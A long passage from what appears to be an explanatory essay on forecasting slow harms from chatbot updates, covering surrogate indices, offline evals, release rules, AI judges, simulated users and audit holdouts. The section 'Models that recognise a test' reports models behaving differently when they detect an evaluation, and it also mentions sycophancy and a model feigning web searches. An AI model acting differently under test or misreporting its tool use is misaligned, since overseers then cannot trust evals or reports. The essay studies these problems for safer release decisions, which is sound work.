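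A chatbot's growing memory violates the last of these assumptions, because after four weeks no participant has a chatbot that remembers nine months of conversations. Novelty can violate stationarity, because people's first month with an update may be unlike any later month.

Loneliness could also be a problem if the company doesn't measure it. Tran and colleagues simulated a streaming service in which a hidden state affected how customers' behaviour developed. The more this state mattered, the more the estimates understated the treatment's effect. A company worried about harm would rather overestimate the effect. In simulations that met the assumptions, the estimates were close to the true effect for treatments of almost any length, but Tran and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data.

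*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* takes a similar approach and tests it on real experiments. It fits one set of equations to people with the update and another to people without it, so each version has its own weights. One equation predicts the surrogates a few weeks ahead, and the company feeds its predictions back in to reach further into the future:

surrogates at week 8 = g(g(surrogates before the trial))

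Here g is the four-week prediction rule for one of the groups. A final equation turns the last set of predicted surrogates into the long-run outcome.

This requires a version of surrogacy at every step, which means the surrogates must carry all of the earlier treatment's influence on what comes later. The rule g must also stay the same over time. The company can partly check whether g is stable by comparing similar people at different points in the trial, for instance by testing whether the link from week one to week two is the same as the link from week three to week four.

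The paper tests the method on two experiments with WeChat's search box. One, which ran for seven weeks with 1.3 million users, added recently opened small apps to the search history. From the first two weeks of data, the method predicted an effect of 1.347 on weekly searching in week seven, and the measured effect was 1.278. The other experiment displayed trending topics to 3.6 million users for 20 weeks. Its effect showed no clear trend for the first seven weeks and then declined steadily, and WeChat didn't launch the feature. With eight to ten weeks of data, the method predicted the decline, while simply extending the early effect did not.

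The method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% across the two experiments, compared with simpler forecasts. However, forecasts that extended the early effect had a smaller mean squared error, which penalises large misses, in five of the paper's six tabulated comparisons. The method's projections were closer to the truth on average, but they varied more because an error in one week's prediction carries over into the next.

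The company's task would be much harder. To get from a four-week trial to month twelve, it would have to apply the rule thirteen times, whereas WeChat's longest relative projection in these comparisons was from two weeks to seven. Small errors can grow large over that many steps. If the company estimated that 0.6 of the extra use carries over each month instead of 0.5, it would predict that use levels off at 0.75 instead of 0.60. With an estimate of 0.8, it would predict 1.50.

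### A year with several models

Both methods assume that people use the same version of the model throughout, and the WeChat method explicitly excludes treatments that change partway. But between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks. Somebody who started using ChatGPT in that period and stayed for a year would have used several versions.

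This makes it unclear what the long-run effect of one update even is. The company could ask what would happen if people kept the warm update for a year, which few of them will do. It could ask about ten weeks with the update followed by the old version, which the method by Tran and colleagues can handle, but in practice a newer model will follow. Sigerson and colleagues suggest defining outcomes by the whole sequence of versions:

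Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z₁₂)

where Z₁ is the version a person has in month one, and so on. The effect of the warm update is then the difference between a sequence that includes it and one that doesn't. In week four the company can't estimate this difference without guessing, because most of the later versions don't exist yet.

Frequent replacement reduces one of the errors. If an update disappears after ten weeks, an index that captures four weeks of exposure misses six weeks, rather than the eleven months it would miss if the update lasted a year. But developers usually build each update on the previous one. A long memory introduced in one update will probably stay in the next, along with the user's stored history.

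The company also cannot safely add up the effects of separate updates. OpenAI thought that each change in its April 2025 update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Sigerson and colleagues list such interactions as an open problem in long-term testing. They add that a system that learns from its users' data will change over time even when nobody is working on it.

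### When the old weights may still hold

The old index works only if the old and new mappings are nearly the same for the behaviour people show with the update. This is most plausible when the update is small, acts through channels the index already measures, and keeps behaviour within the range of the records. A reminder to take a break after an hour of chatting might qualify, because it would affect people mainly by shortening their conversations. The personalisation experiments at Netflix, in which an index did well, also tested changes of this type.

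The amount of engineering behind a change is a poor guide to whether it is small in this sense. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle, but afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The two tutors in Turkey differed only in their instructions. A small effect on the surrogates doesn't show that a change is small either, because an update can make each minute of use more harmful without changing how many minutes people spend.

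Most workshop participants thought an index works well only within one class of changes, and can go out of date even there. The DoorDash data support this view. For each of about 1,000 metrics, Hartog and colleagues tested whether the link between early and late effects was the same in the 50 most similar cases as in all the others. It differed detectably for about 77% of the metrics, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Different kinds of change may follow different mappings, or a single mapping may be curved. In either case, using one set of linear weights for every change would be wrong.

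In week four, the company can run a partial check. It can use the week-one surrogates to predict the week-four problematic-use score, and test whether the weights differ between people with and without the update. A clear difference would suggest that the update has changed how early behaviour leads to later trouble, although a hidden cause such as loneliness could also produce one. If the weights are similar, the company has some reason to trust the old mapping for the next few weeks, but much less reason to trust it for month nine, when the chatbot's memory will cover eight more months of the user's life.

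## Using offline evals as the short-run measure in a release decision

The methods described so far need people to use the update for at least a few weeks. Developers often want to decide sooner, using an *offline eval*, which scores a system's outputs on a fixed set of tasks without real users. For example, the company might send the warm chatbot 1,000 messages about loneliness and quarrels and count how many replies encourage the user to rely on it. The company could do this in an afternoon, before releasing the update.

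A surrogate index can't include an offline eval score. The index comes from a regression across people, which needs both a short-run and a long-run measure for each person. The company can score each user's problematic use, but it has no eval score for any user because an offline eval scores a set of replies.

A developer may know how much each past update changed the eval score and how much it changed the outcome in an A/B test. Schultzberg works out when these pairs of effects justify releasing the next update without an A/B test. The key requirement is *trial-level surrogacy*, which means that across many past changes, effects on the eval predict effects on the outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where statisticians ask whether drugs' effects on a marker predict their effects on survival across many trials.

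Schultzberg's outcomes are product metrics, such as whether a support agent solves a customer's problem. Nobody seems to have extended the method to a harm that takes a year to appear.

### Why an accurate eval isn't enough

Developers usually validate an eval by checking that its automated grader agrees with human graders, or that it ranks models in the same order as people do. An eval can pass both checks and still mislead developers about an update, because its prompts stay the same while users change their behavior in response to the update.

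*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two models that help people write emails. Both write a usable routine email 90% of the time. For a difficult email, such as one that raises concerns about a team's direction, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model is therefore at least as good on any fixed set of prompts. But its routine emails are often excellent, so most of its users ask for a difficult one next, while most users of the old model ask for another routine one. Over two requests, the new model succeeds 81% of the time and the old one 87%, so an A/B test that counted successes would favour the old model even though it is worse.

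An offline eval could be a misleading measure of a slow harm. A warmer chatbot might answer every personal question in the eval better, but also lead people to ask it many more personal questions. If each of those conversations carries some risk, total harm could rise even though every reply improved.

Li also derives a condition under which the two methods must rank the models the same way:

gap on the old model's prompts ≥ share of prompts that change type × range of the new model's success rates

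For the second request in the email example, the new model is better by 4.4 points on the prompts that users of the old model send. About 78% of prompts change type, and the new model's success rates span 20 points, so the right-hand side is 0.78 × 20 = 15.6 points. The condition fails because 4.4 is less than 15.6. A company can estimate the gap and the range before release, but it has to guess what share of prompts will change type, using earlier releases as a guide.

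### Surrogacy within a trial and across trials

The surrogacy assumption behind the index concerns users within a single trial. Schultzberg proves that this assumption neither implies trial-level surrogacy nor follows from it, by constructing examples of each holding without the other.

In the first construction, surrogacy holds within every trial. Imagine four updates that affect some later benefit only by changing users' satisfaction:

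| Update | Effect on satisfaction | Later benefit per point of satisfaction | Effect on later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each trial, once the company knows how satisfied a user is, knowing which version the user had doesn't improve its prediction of long-run harm. But an update is as likely to do harm as good, whether it raises satisfaction by 1 point or 2. Something like this could happen if satisfaction sometimes came from solved problems and sometimes from flattery.

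The other construction gives the opposite result. Suppose each update changes average satisfaction and average later benefit by the same amount, but within each trial group a person's satisfaction is unrelated to their benefit. If an update raises both averages by 2 points, people with the update can expect 2 points more benefit than equally satisfied people without it, so surrogacy fails within the trial. Across updates, however, the effect on satisfaction perfectly predicts the effect on benefit.

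Validating a surrogate index in a long trial gives a company no evidence that its offline evals predict harm. To get that evidence, the company has to check the evals against a series of past updates.

### The rule for releasing, testing or rejecting

Schultzberg's rule uses a log of past changes, each with an estimated effect on the eval, an estimated effect in an A/B test, and the standard errors of both. It assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, and that the true effects on the eval and in the A/B test follow a joint normal distribution.

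The running example is an invented support agent with 200 past changes. The eval checks whether sampled replies resolve a customer's request correctly under company policy. The online outcome is the share of customers who get their problem solved without needing a human or coming back within seven days. All effects are in percentage points.

| | Average true effect | Variance of true effects | Variance from noise |
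|---|---|---|---|
| Eval | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Online outcome | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The true squared correlation is 0.6, so differences in eval effects account for 60% of the variance in online effects. The relationship looks much weaker in the log, because noise makes up a fifth of the variance in the estimated eval effects and half of the variance in the estimated online effects:

0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

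A team that relied on the uncorrected 0.24 might discard a useful eval. The rule avoids this by subtracting the noise variances, which can be calculated from the standard errors. Schultzberg also simulated noisier logs of 200 changes, in which noise made up half of the variance on both measures and the true value was 0.5. The uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected one was too high by 0.03. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

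The noise here hides the relationship rather than exaggerating it because the eval and the A/B test use separate data. If the team ran its eval on the same conversations that the A/B test measured, the two estimates would share noise, which can make the relationship look stronger than it is. The same problem can arise when both effects come from the same users.

With the noise removed, the team can make a prediction for a new change whose eval result is x:

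predicted online effect = μ_Y + C/(V_S + σ²) × (x − μ_S)

variance of the true effect around it = V_Y − C²/(V_S + σ²)

The μs are the average true effects and the Vs are their variances, with S for the eval and Y for the online outcome. C is the covariance of the true effects, here 0.465, and σ² is the noise variance of the new eval result, here 1. Each extra point on the eval therefore raises the predicted online effect by 0.093 points, and the true online effect has a standard deviation of 0.22 points around the prediction.

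The bell curve then gives the chance that the true effect has the wrong sign. A team that accepts a 10% risk releases the change if the chance of a zero or negative online effect is at most 10%, rejects it if the chance of a positive effect is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

| Eval result | Predicted online effect | Chance that the true effect is zero or negative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
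| +4.00 | +0.38 | 4% | release |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | release |
| +1.00 | +0.10 | 33% | A/B test |
| −1.00 | −0.09 | 66% | A/B test |
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | reject |

The thresholds are thus +2.94 and −3.02 points. The rule releases about 14% of changes, rejects about 6%, and leaves the other 80% for an A/B test. Only about 5% of the releases are mistakes, because most changes that pass clear the threshold by a margin. A team that keeps revising a change until it just passes would lose that margin.

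If the relationship were weaker, with a true squared correlation of 0.3, the release threshold would rise to 4.84 points, and the team could use the rule to decide only about 3% of changes without an A/B test.

The thresholds also depend on averages and variances that the team has to estimate from its log. Schultzberg simulated the effect of this estimation on a rule meant to keep the risk of a wrong release at or below 5%. With 100 past changes in the log, the risk averaged 3.3% but exceeded 5% in one in five simulated logs. With 400 past changes, it exceeded 5% in 6% of simulated logs.

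### When an AI judge grades the replies

Many evals use a language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes matter little if it is equally accurate on the old and new systems, because they shrink every measured effect by the same proportion. They become a problem when the judge is less accurate on one system than on the other.

Suppose 63% of the old support agent's replies are good and 65% of the new one's are. The judge passes 90% of good replies and, by mistake, 5% of bad ones. With equal accuracy on both systems, it would pass 58.55% of the old agent's replies and 60.25% of the new one's. The true gain of 2 points would appear as 1.7. Now suppose the new agent writes in a style the judge doesn't recognise as readily, so that the judge passes only 87% of its good replies:

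old: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The real gain of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Running the eval on more tasks would not correct this estimate, but it would make the team more confident in it.

In an eval for harm, the same problem can make a worse system look better. For example, a new system might give harmful replies 12% of the time, up from 10%, but phrase them more subtly. If the judge catches 90% of the old system's harmful replies and 60% of the new one's, the measured rate falls from 9% to 7.2% (ignoring false alarms). A judge may also give higher scores to text it wrote itself, which matters if a developer grades its new model with a copy of that model.

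If the judge's accuracy differs between the two systems, the team can correct for the difference by having people grade a sample of replies from both and estimating the judge's accuracy on each. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between the systems, a measured effect of −0.25 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2.

### Pooling prompt changes with model swaps

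Pooling different kinds of change to lengthen a short log can hide how well the eval predicts the online effects of each kind. Schultzberg simulated a log that mixed two kinds, one resembling prompt changes and the other resembling swaps of the underlying model. The squared correlation between eval and online effects was 0.72 for the prompt changes, 0.02 for the model swaps, and 0.27 for the two pooled.

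The pooled rule was meant to keep mistakes to 5% of releases. It released 9.8% of model swaps, and 10.6% of those releases were mistakes, more than twice the intended rate. A rule based on model swaps alone would have required an eval gain of 13.5 points and sent every swap to an A/B test.

Pooling can produce a correlation that is absent within each kind of change. Suppose one kind usually does badly on both measures and another usually does well on both, but within each kind the eval doesn't predict the other measure. The pooled points form two clouds, one low and one high, and a line through both slopes upwards. In Schultzberg's example the pooled squared correlation is 0.81. For the same reason, a benchmark may track user satisfaction across several generations of models, each better than the last at almost everything, but be useless for judging a small update.

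The team should therefore define the kinds of change before looking at the results, and check whether the slope is the same in each. The team can still miss a kind it hasn't thought of. In another simulation, one change in five came from an unrecognised group with a weaker link between the eval and the outcome. The estimated correlation for the whole log was about right, but 26% of the releases were mistakes, when the rule was supposed to keep this to at most 10%.

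### Headlines and customer support

Schultzberg also applied the rule to real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for its articles on randomly chosen visitors. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline conveyed what the reader would get, on a scale from 0 to 100. The online outcome was the share of visitors who clicked. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 tests, with one pair of headlines from each.

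The squared correlation between the eval effects and the effects on clicks was just 0.023 even after correcting for noise, which accounted for only 7% of the variance in the estimated eval effects and 26% of the variance in the estimated effects on clicks. The rule would have required an eval gain of 134 points to release a headline, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so it sent every headline to an A/B test instead.

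Releasing nothing was the right response to an uninformative eval. The eval measured clarity and the outcome was clicks, so a weak relationship is unsurprising, and we can learn little from the result about evals that are closer to their outcome. An AI developer could easily have a similar mismatch, for instance if it used an eval of politeness to predict dependence. Because the rule released nothing, we also can't tell from the data how often its releases would have been mistakes.

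*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging example. It describes ten versions of an agent that the bank Nubank built for customers asking where their new card is. Nubank compared each version with its older support system in live use. Versions that failed the evals less often also satisfied customers more. The two best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 points below the old system's, and the customer satisfaction score was 37 points higher. Another version improved only slightly on both measures.

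Ten versions are too few for the rule, and they weren't independent. Nubank compared them all with the same old system, so an error in measuring that system would affect every comparison. Later versions added tools and instructions to earlier ones, and two of the ten differed in the underlying model, so the log mixes different kinds of change. Nubank also used the evals to drop unpromising versions. The results show that evals can track a product metric closely when they test the exact task customers want done, but problematic use a year later is much further from anything an eval can score.

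### What changes when the outcome is a slow harm

Eighty per cent of changes to the support agent fall back to an A/B test, which produces a result within weeks. An A/B test that measured problematic use at twelve months would take a year. The company would have to delay the release, or run a four-week trial and rely on the surrogate index with all its assumptions.

Building the log would also take too long. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year, a developer would need 20 years to log 100 updates. Developers make small prompt changes more often, but a log of those changes may not apply to a new model.

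Each entry in the log would also be noisy. Suppose the true effects of past updates on the twelve-month score have a standard deviation of half a point. In an experiment with 2,200 people per group, the standard error is 0.45 points, as calculated earlier, so real differences between updates make up about 55% of the variance in the log. With 110 people per group, roughly as many as in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, that share would be only 6%. The company can in principle subtract the variance due to noise, but with groups that small, so little would remain that the answer would be almost arbitrary.

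Past safety checks make the log harder to interpret. A developer that withholds updates with bad eval results has long-run data only on the updates that passed, and the noise correction can then exaggerate the relationship between eval results and long-run outcomes. In Schultzberg's example, the true squared correlation is 0.6 and the log contains only changes with above-average eval results. These results vary so little that the correction subtracts more variance than they have, and the estimate comes out as 1. A different method can correct for the selection if the developer knows exactly what rule it used to withhold updates.

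The company could avoid a year's wait by chaining two predictions. It would use a log of ordinary A/B tests to learn how eval effects predict week-four behaviour, and then use the surrogate index to predict month-twelve outcomes from that behaviour. But the errors accumulate. If each step accounts for 60% of the variance in the next set of effects, and the errors are unrelated, the eval accounts for only 36% of the variance in long-run effects. With the support agent's other numbers unchanged, the release threshold would rise from 2.94 to about 4.3 points, and the team could decide about 5% of changes on evals alone, down from about 20%.

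The rule also controls only the chance that an effect has the wrong sign. This is reasonable for a product metric, where a slightly harmful release does little damage. For harm to users, the size of the effect matters at least as much, because an update with a 5% chance of making things worse might make them much worse. The company could replace zero with the largest rise in harm it would tolerate and calculate the chance of exceeding that. The result would depend heavily on the tail of the bell curve, where a log of past releases contains the least information.

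### Models that recognise a test

An eval is also a poor guide if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Suppose both versions of the chatbot encourage dependence in 10% of real conversations, but never do so when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises half of the eval's prompts as tests and the new one recognises 80%, the measured rate falls from 5% to 2%, even though the rate in real conversations is still 10%.

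Models can recognise many tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. For each kind of conventional eval, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The model was asked to make this distinction, but in some evals of its alignment it also raised the possibility of a test unprompted in more than a quarter of cases. The classification results don't show how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

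Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more realistic kind of eval. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted how often the replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The researchers used these rates to forecast misbehaviour after the release, then checked the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model. GPT-5.2 classified the replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it classified real ones that way.

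This is the closest existing test of whether evals predict a harm-related outcome, and the results are mixed. Among categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. Across all categories, the replays were right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst error was for cases where a model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the live one, which better engineering might remove.

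The forecasts covered only three releases in one family of models. They also predicted what the model would write, which is far from predicting how it would affect the people who read it. The same AI grader scored both the forecast and the outcome, so any kind of misbehaviour it fails to detect would be missing from both. And a harm that builds up over a long series of acceptable replies, like the advice about quarrels described at the start, might not be counted in any category.

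Replaying old conversations also keeps the users' messages fixed, so it can't show whether a new model leads people to ask for different things. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that continued the conversation for several turns, but users have much more time to change their habits over a year.

### Simulated users as another layer of surrogacy

To capture how users react, a developer could also simulate the users with a language model. The developer would give the model a description of each person, assign each simulated person to one version of the chatbot, and record what they do. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats the simulated response as a surrogate for the real person's response.

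This again requires surrogacy and comparability, with the simulated response as the surrogate and the real response as the outcome. If both hold, the simulated responses needn't match the real ones, because the developer can correct them with a regression on human data.

Persson and colleagues tested this on 417 pairs of Upworthy headlines in which only one was a question. Real visitors clicked on the questions 0.116 percentage points less often. GPT-4o-mini predicted a difference of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Correcting its predictions with machine learning raised the estimate to between 0.072 and 0.079 points, about two-thirds of the real effect. The remaining gap could be due to chance.

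Other comparisons with people have found that simulations get the direction of an effect right more reliably than its size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of them with an AI-generated credibility label. When three language models simulated the same people, the labels shifted all three models' ratings in the same direction as the human ratings. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, and 17% in a small Llama model's.

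Simulated users also tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The models were more cooperative than the people, gave all their information at once and rarely complained about mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them. The models also rated the service more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

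A simulated customer who never gets frustrated makes a support agent look better than it is. The error is probably larger for slow harms, because the simulation would have to reproduce how months of conversation change a lonely person's habits and friendships, and there is little human data to correct it with.

Persson and colleagues point out that predicting long-run outcomes this way takes two layers of surrogates, with simulated responses standing in for people's short-run behaviour and that behaviour standing in for the long-run outcome. The fractions of the effect captured at each stage multiply. If the simulation captured 39% of the short-run effect, as it did for the headlines before correction, and the index captured half of the long-run effect, as in the development trials, the predicted harm would be about a fifth of the true harm.

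The assumptions are also hardest to defend for a new kind of update, which is when a developer would most like to avoid experimenting on people. For such updates, Persson and colleagues suggest a small pilot with real users, which should be larger the more novel the update is and the more serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A pilot of a few weeks could correct the simulated short-run effects, but the developer would still need the surrogate index to predict the harm at twelve months.

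## Putting bounds on the score, auditing it and reporting it

At the end of week four, the invented company has a score that predicts a harm of 1.8 points, but it has no way to test the assumptions behind that score. It can still calculate how wrong the score could be under stated limits on how far those assumptions fail, and it can arrange to measure the actual error later.

### Dropping an assumption altogether

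Athey and colleagues work out which effects remain possible if researchers drop either surrogacy or comparability and keep the other assumptions. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, every effect remains possible. For example, if the company drops surrogacy, its records still show the average later score of participants with the same week-four behaviour, but not the separate averages for those with and without the update. One group could have done arbitrarily badly, as long as the other did well enough to produce the same average.

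A yes-or-no outcome limits how far apart the groups can be. Suppose the company predicts that 4% of people on the old version and 6% of people with the update will score above 60, or 5% of all participants. Without assuming surrogacy, these cases might all be in the update group, making its share 10% and the other group's 0%, or the reverse. The true effect could therefore be anything from −10 to +10 percentage points, although the index predicts +2. This range assumes that everyone's predicted risk is well below one half. The effect on the average problematic-use score is also limited, because the score runs from 0 to 100. The predicted averages of 20.0 and 21.8 give an overall average of 20.9, so the effect could be anything from −41.8 to +41.8 points.

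If the company assumes surrogacy but not comparability, the range of possible effects depends on how much the update changes behaviour. In the earlier example with heavy and light users, the update raised the share of heavy users by 10 percentage points. If the records can't be used to infer how the two groups' scores differ in the trial, heavy users might score 100 points more than light users or 100 points less, so the effect lies between −10 and +10 points.

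The ranges are also wide in real data. For the Californian job-training programme, with six quarters of surrogates, Athey and colleagues estimate that the effect on the employment rate lies between −0.186 and 0.124 without assuming surrogacy, and between −0.076 and 0.194 without assuming comparability. Both ranges contain the measured effect of 0.064, but they also contain zero, so neither shows whether the programme helped or hurt. They are the narrowest ranges that the data and the remaining assumptions allow, so a larger sample would not shrink them towards the true effect.

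Medicine has the same problem with high blood pressure, one of its most trusted markers. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) uses it as a surrogate for death within ten years and allows for unmeasured causes of both. For every death rate the researchers tried, the range of possible effects of blood pressure drugs on deaths included zero. They recommend also collecting data on long-term deaths when developing these drugs.

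### Limiting the size of the error

A company can get a more useful range by assuming that surrogacy is violated only to a limited extent. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that a sensitivity analysis is usually informative only if researchers limit how far reality may depart from the assumptions.

The error in the score is the average gap between the new short-to-long mapping and the old one. If that gap is at most c points in either direction, then

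1.8 − c ≤ true harm ≤ 1.8 + c

This doesn't account for chance error. The 95% interval for the score ran from about 1.3 to 2.3, and the company can allow for both kinds of error by extending that interval by c at each end.

| Limit c | Range for the harm | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 2.8 | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 to 3.8 | −0.7 to 4.3 |

The score keeps its sign only while c is below 1.8, or below about 1.3 once the company allows for chance. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020), which deals with a different assumption, calls such a threshold a *breakdown point*, the furthest that researchers can relax an assumption and still draw the same conclusion. The company can report its breakdown point without choosing a value of c, and readers who know the product can judge whether an error that large is plausible.

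For a release decision, the top of the range usually matters more than the sign. Suppose the company will tolerate a rise in harm of at most 3 points. With a limit of 1, the top of the range is below 3 points, but not once sampling error is included.

Athey and colleagues also give a range based on a limit c, but their c has a different meaning. They assume comparability, and limit the gap between trial participants with and without the update who have the same surrogates and characteristics. In a trial with equal odds, their range is

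predicted effect ± c × E[4r(1 − r)]

where r is again the chance that a participant with given surrogates and characteristics has the update. The extra factor is never above 1. The invented update shifts behaviour only slightly, so the factor is about 0.98 (if the surrogates roughly follow a bell curve) and the two ranges almost coincide. If an update changed behaviour so much that the surrogates nearly revealed who had it, the factor would be close to zero and the published range would be very narrow. That would be false comfort for a company whose records come only from people on the old version, because the new mapping could still be very different from the old one.

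If only comparability fails, the factor is the average of 4|r − ½|, about 0.24 for the invented update. A gap of 2 points between the trial and the records would therefore change the predicted effect by at most about half a point.

### Choosing the limit from past updates

The company needs evidence for its choice of c, because otherwise it could pick whatever value gives the result it wants. The best evidence is how wrong the index was about earlier updates. Once the twelve-month scores from a trial are available, the company can subtract the predicted effect from the measured one. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* warns that an error of zero in one study doesn't imply that the index will work in another, so the company needs errors from several updates.

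Suppose it has followed eight similar updates for a year. On average the index was 0.5 points too low, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.8. Some of that variation is noise in the experiments. If each error has a standard error of 0.43, as in the earlier example with 2,200 people per group, the true errors have a standard deviation of about

√(0.8² − 0.43²) ≈ 0.67

Errors within two standard deviations of the average run from roughly −0.8 to +1.8 points. For a new update with a score of 1.8, the harm would probably lie between about 1.0 and 3.6 points. The company could use these unequal limits instead of a single c, since its index has tended to understate harm. Eight updates give only a rough estimate of the spread, though, so the company should widen the limits somewhat.

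A company with no long experiments has to borrow an estimate of its index's error from other fields. In the nine development trials that Bernard and colleagues studied, predictions were typically off by about 0.10 standard deviations of the long-run outcome. If twelve-month scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an equally inaccurate index would typically be off by 2 points, which is more than the predicted harm. Cash grants and deworming pills are very different from chatbots, so this figure is only a starting point. But a company that assumes a much smaller error should explain why its index would do better.

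### How decisions remove the evidence

If the company uses the score to decide whether to release an update, it can't make the twelve-month comparison it needs to check the score. If the score is low, everyone gets the update and nobody stays on the old version for comparison. If the score is high, the company withholds the update and has no users to follow for twelve months.

Schultzberg studies this problem for a company that uses a change's offline eval to decide whether to release, test or reject it. The company runs A/B tests only on changes with middling eval results. Those tests can show that the eval still works for middling changes, but the data are compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the changes released without a test.

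Schultzberg simulated an eval that stops working for the changes that score best, as could happen if developers learn to raise eval scores without helping users. Each batch had 150 candidate changes, and the release rule was meant to keep mistakes to 10% of releases. From the seventh batch on, each point of true improvement on the eval beyond 2 points slightly lowered the online outcome. The rule kept releasing about 19 changes per batch, of which about 6 had no benefit or did harm. A monitor using the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

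The remedy is an *audit experiment*, in which the company picks an update at random from those it has decided to release and keeps some users on the old version for comparison. When Schultzberg's simulated company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four batches. The number of bad releases after the change fell from 59 to 23 per run. The audits didn't delay releases, because they ran alongside them.

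The random choice matters because companies otherwise continue an unrepresentative set of experiments. Platforms stop bad treatments early and, as Sigerson and colleagues report, reserve long holdouts for the most important changes. Staff may also use information that isn't in the index to decide which experiments to continue. The errors in such a set could be much larger or smaller than those in ordinary releases.

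An AI developer could not copy the simulated audits directly, because they need many releases. Auditing 40% of 19 releases for three and a half batches means about 27 audits, more than five years of major updates at GPT-4o's pace. The developer should therefore audit every major update, use random selection only for small, frequent changes, and make each audit large enough to be informative on its own.

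### How large an audit has to be

For an effect on twelve-month scores, the audit needs a *long-run holdout*, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for the whole year. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a more cautious figure than the 15 used earlier, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1.8 points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people it needs in each group at the end is

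2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 1.8² ≈ 1,940

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the effect to be detected would quadruple the number.

Many participants will not answer a survey a year later. If 37% respond, as in the Character.AI panel, the company has to recruit about 5,200 people per group, or 10,500 in all. Short trials lose far fewer participants. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 155 of 183 participants (85%) completed three weeks, and 133 answered another survey four weeks later. With an 85% response rate, the company would need only about 2,300 people per group. Paying people to answer the final survey could be cheaper than recruiting thousands more. It would also reduce the bias that arises if the people who drop out differ between the groups.

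The company should also survey people who have stopped using the chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI by then, and those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to have continued. If an update makes people less likely to quit, comparing only current users would mean comparing different kinds of people, even though the company assigned the versions at random.

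Checking the index takes more people than detecting harm does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point error in the index, the company would need roughly 7,000 people per group at follow-up.

An audit that finds no significant error is therefore weak evidence that the index is right. Chen measured how weak it is in simulated experiments where 20% of participants had known long-run outcomes, using the test that compares the index with PPI++. With 10,000 participants, direct effects that made up 9% to 37% of the total effect made the index's intervals unreliable, but the test usually missed them. With 100,000 participants, the same was true of direct effects of 3% to 16%. The larger sample made the test more sensitive, but it also narrowed the index's interval, so smaller errors were enough to make it unreliable.

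The company should report the estimated error and its interval instead of a pass or a fail. For example, if an audit puts the error at 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.43, the index could be from about 0.4 points too high to 1.2 points too low. The company could then use 1.2 as the minimum for c when it scores the next update of the same kind.

### Retired models, consent and cost

A year-long holdout is awkward when developers replace models every few months. To learn the effect of one update, the company has to freeze both the update and the previous version for a year while other users switch to newer models. It would have to pay to run both versions and fix security problems in them without changing how they respond to users. The company may have retired both by the time the result arrives, but the result would still show how far off the index was and whether features that survive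 in later models, such as a long memory, do harm.

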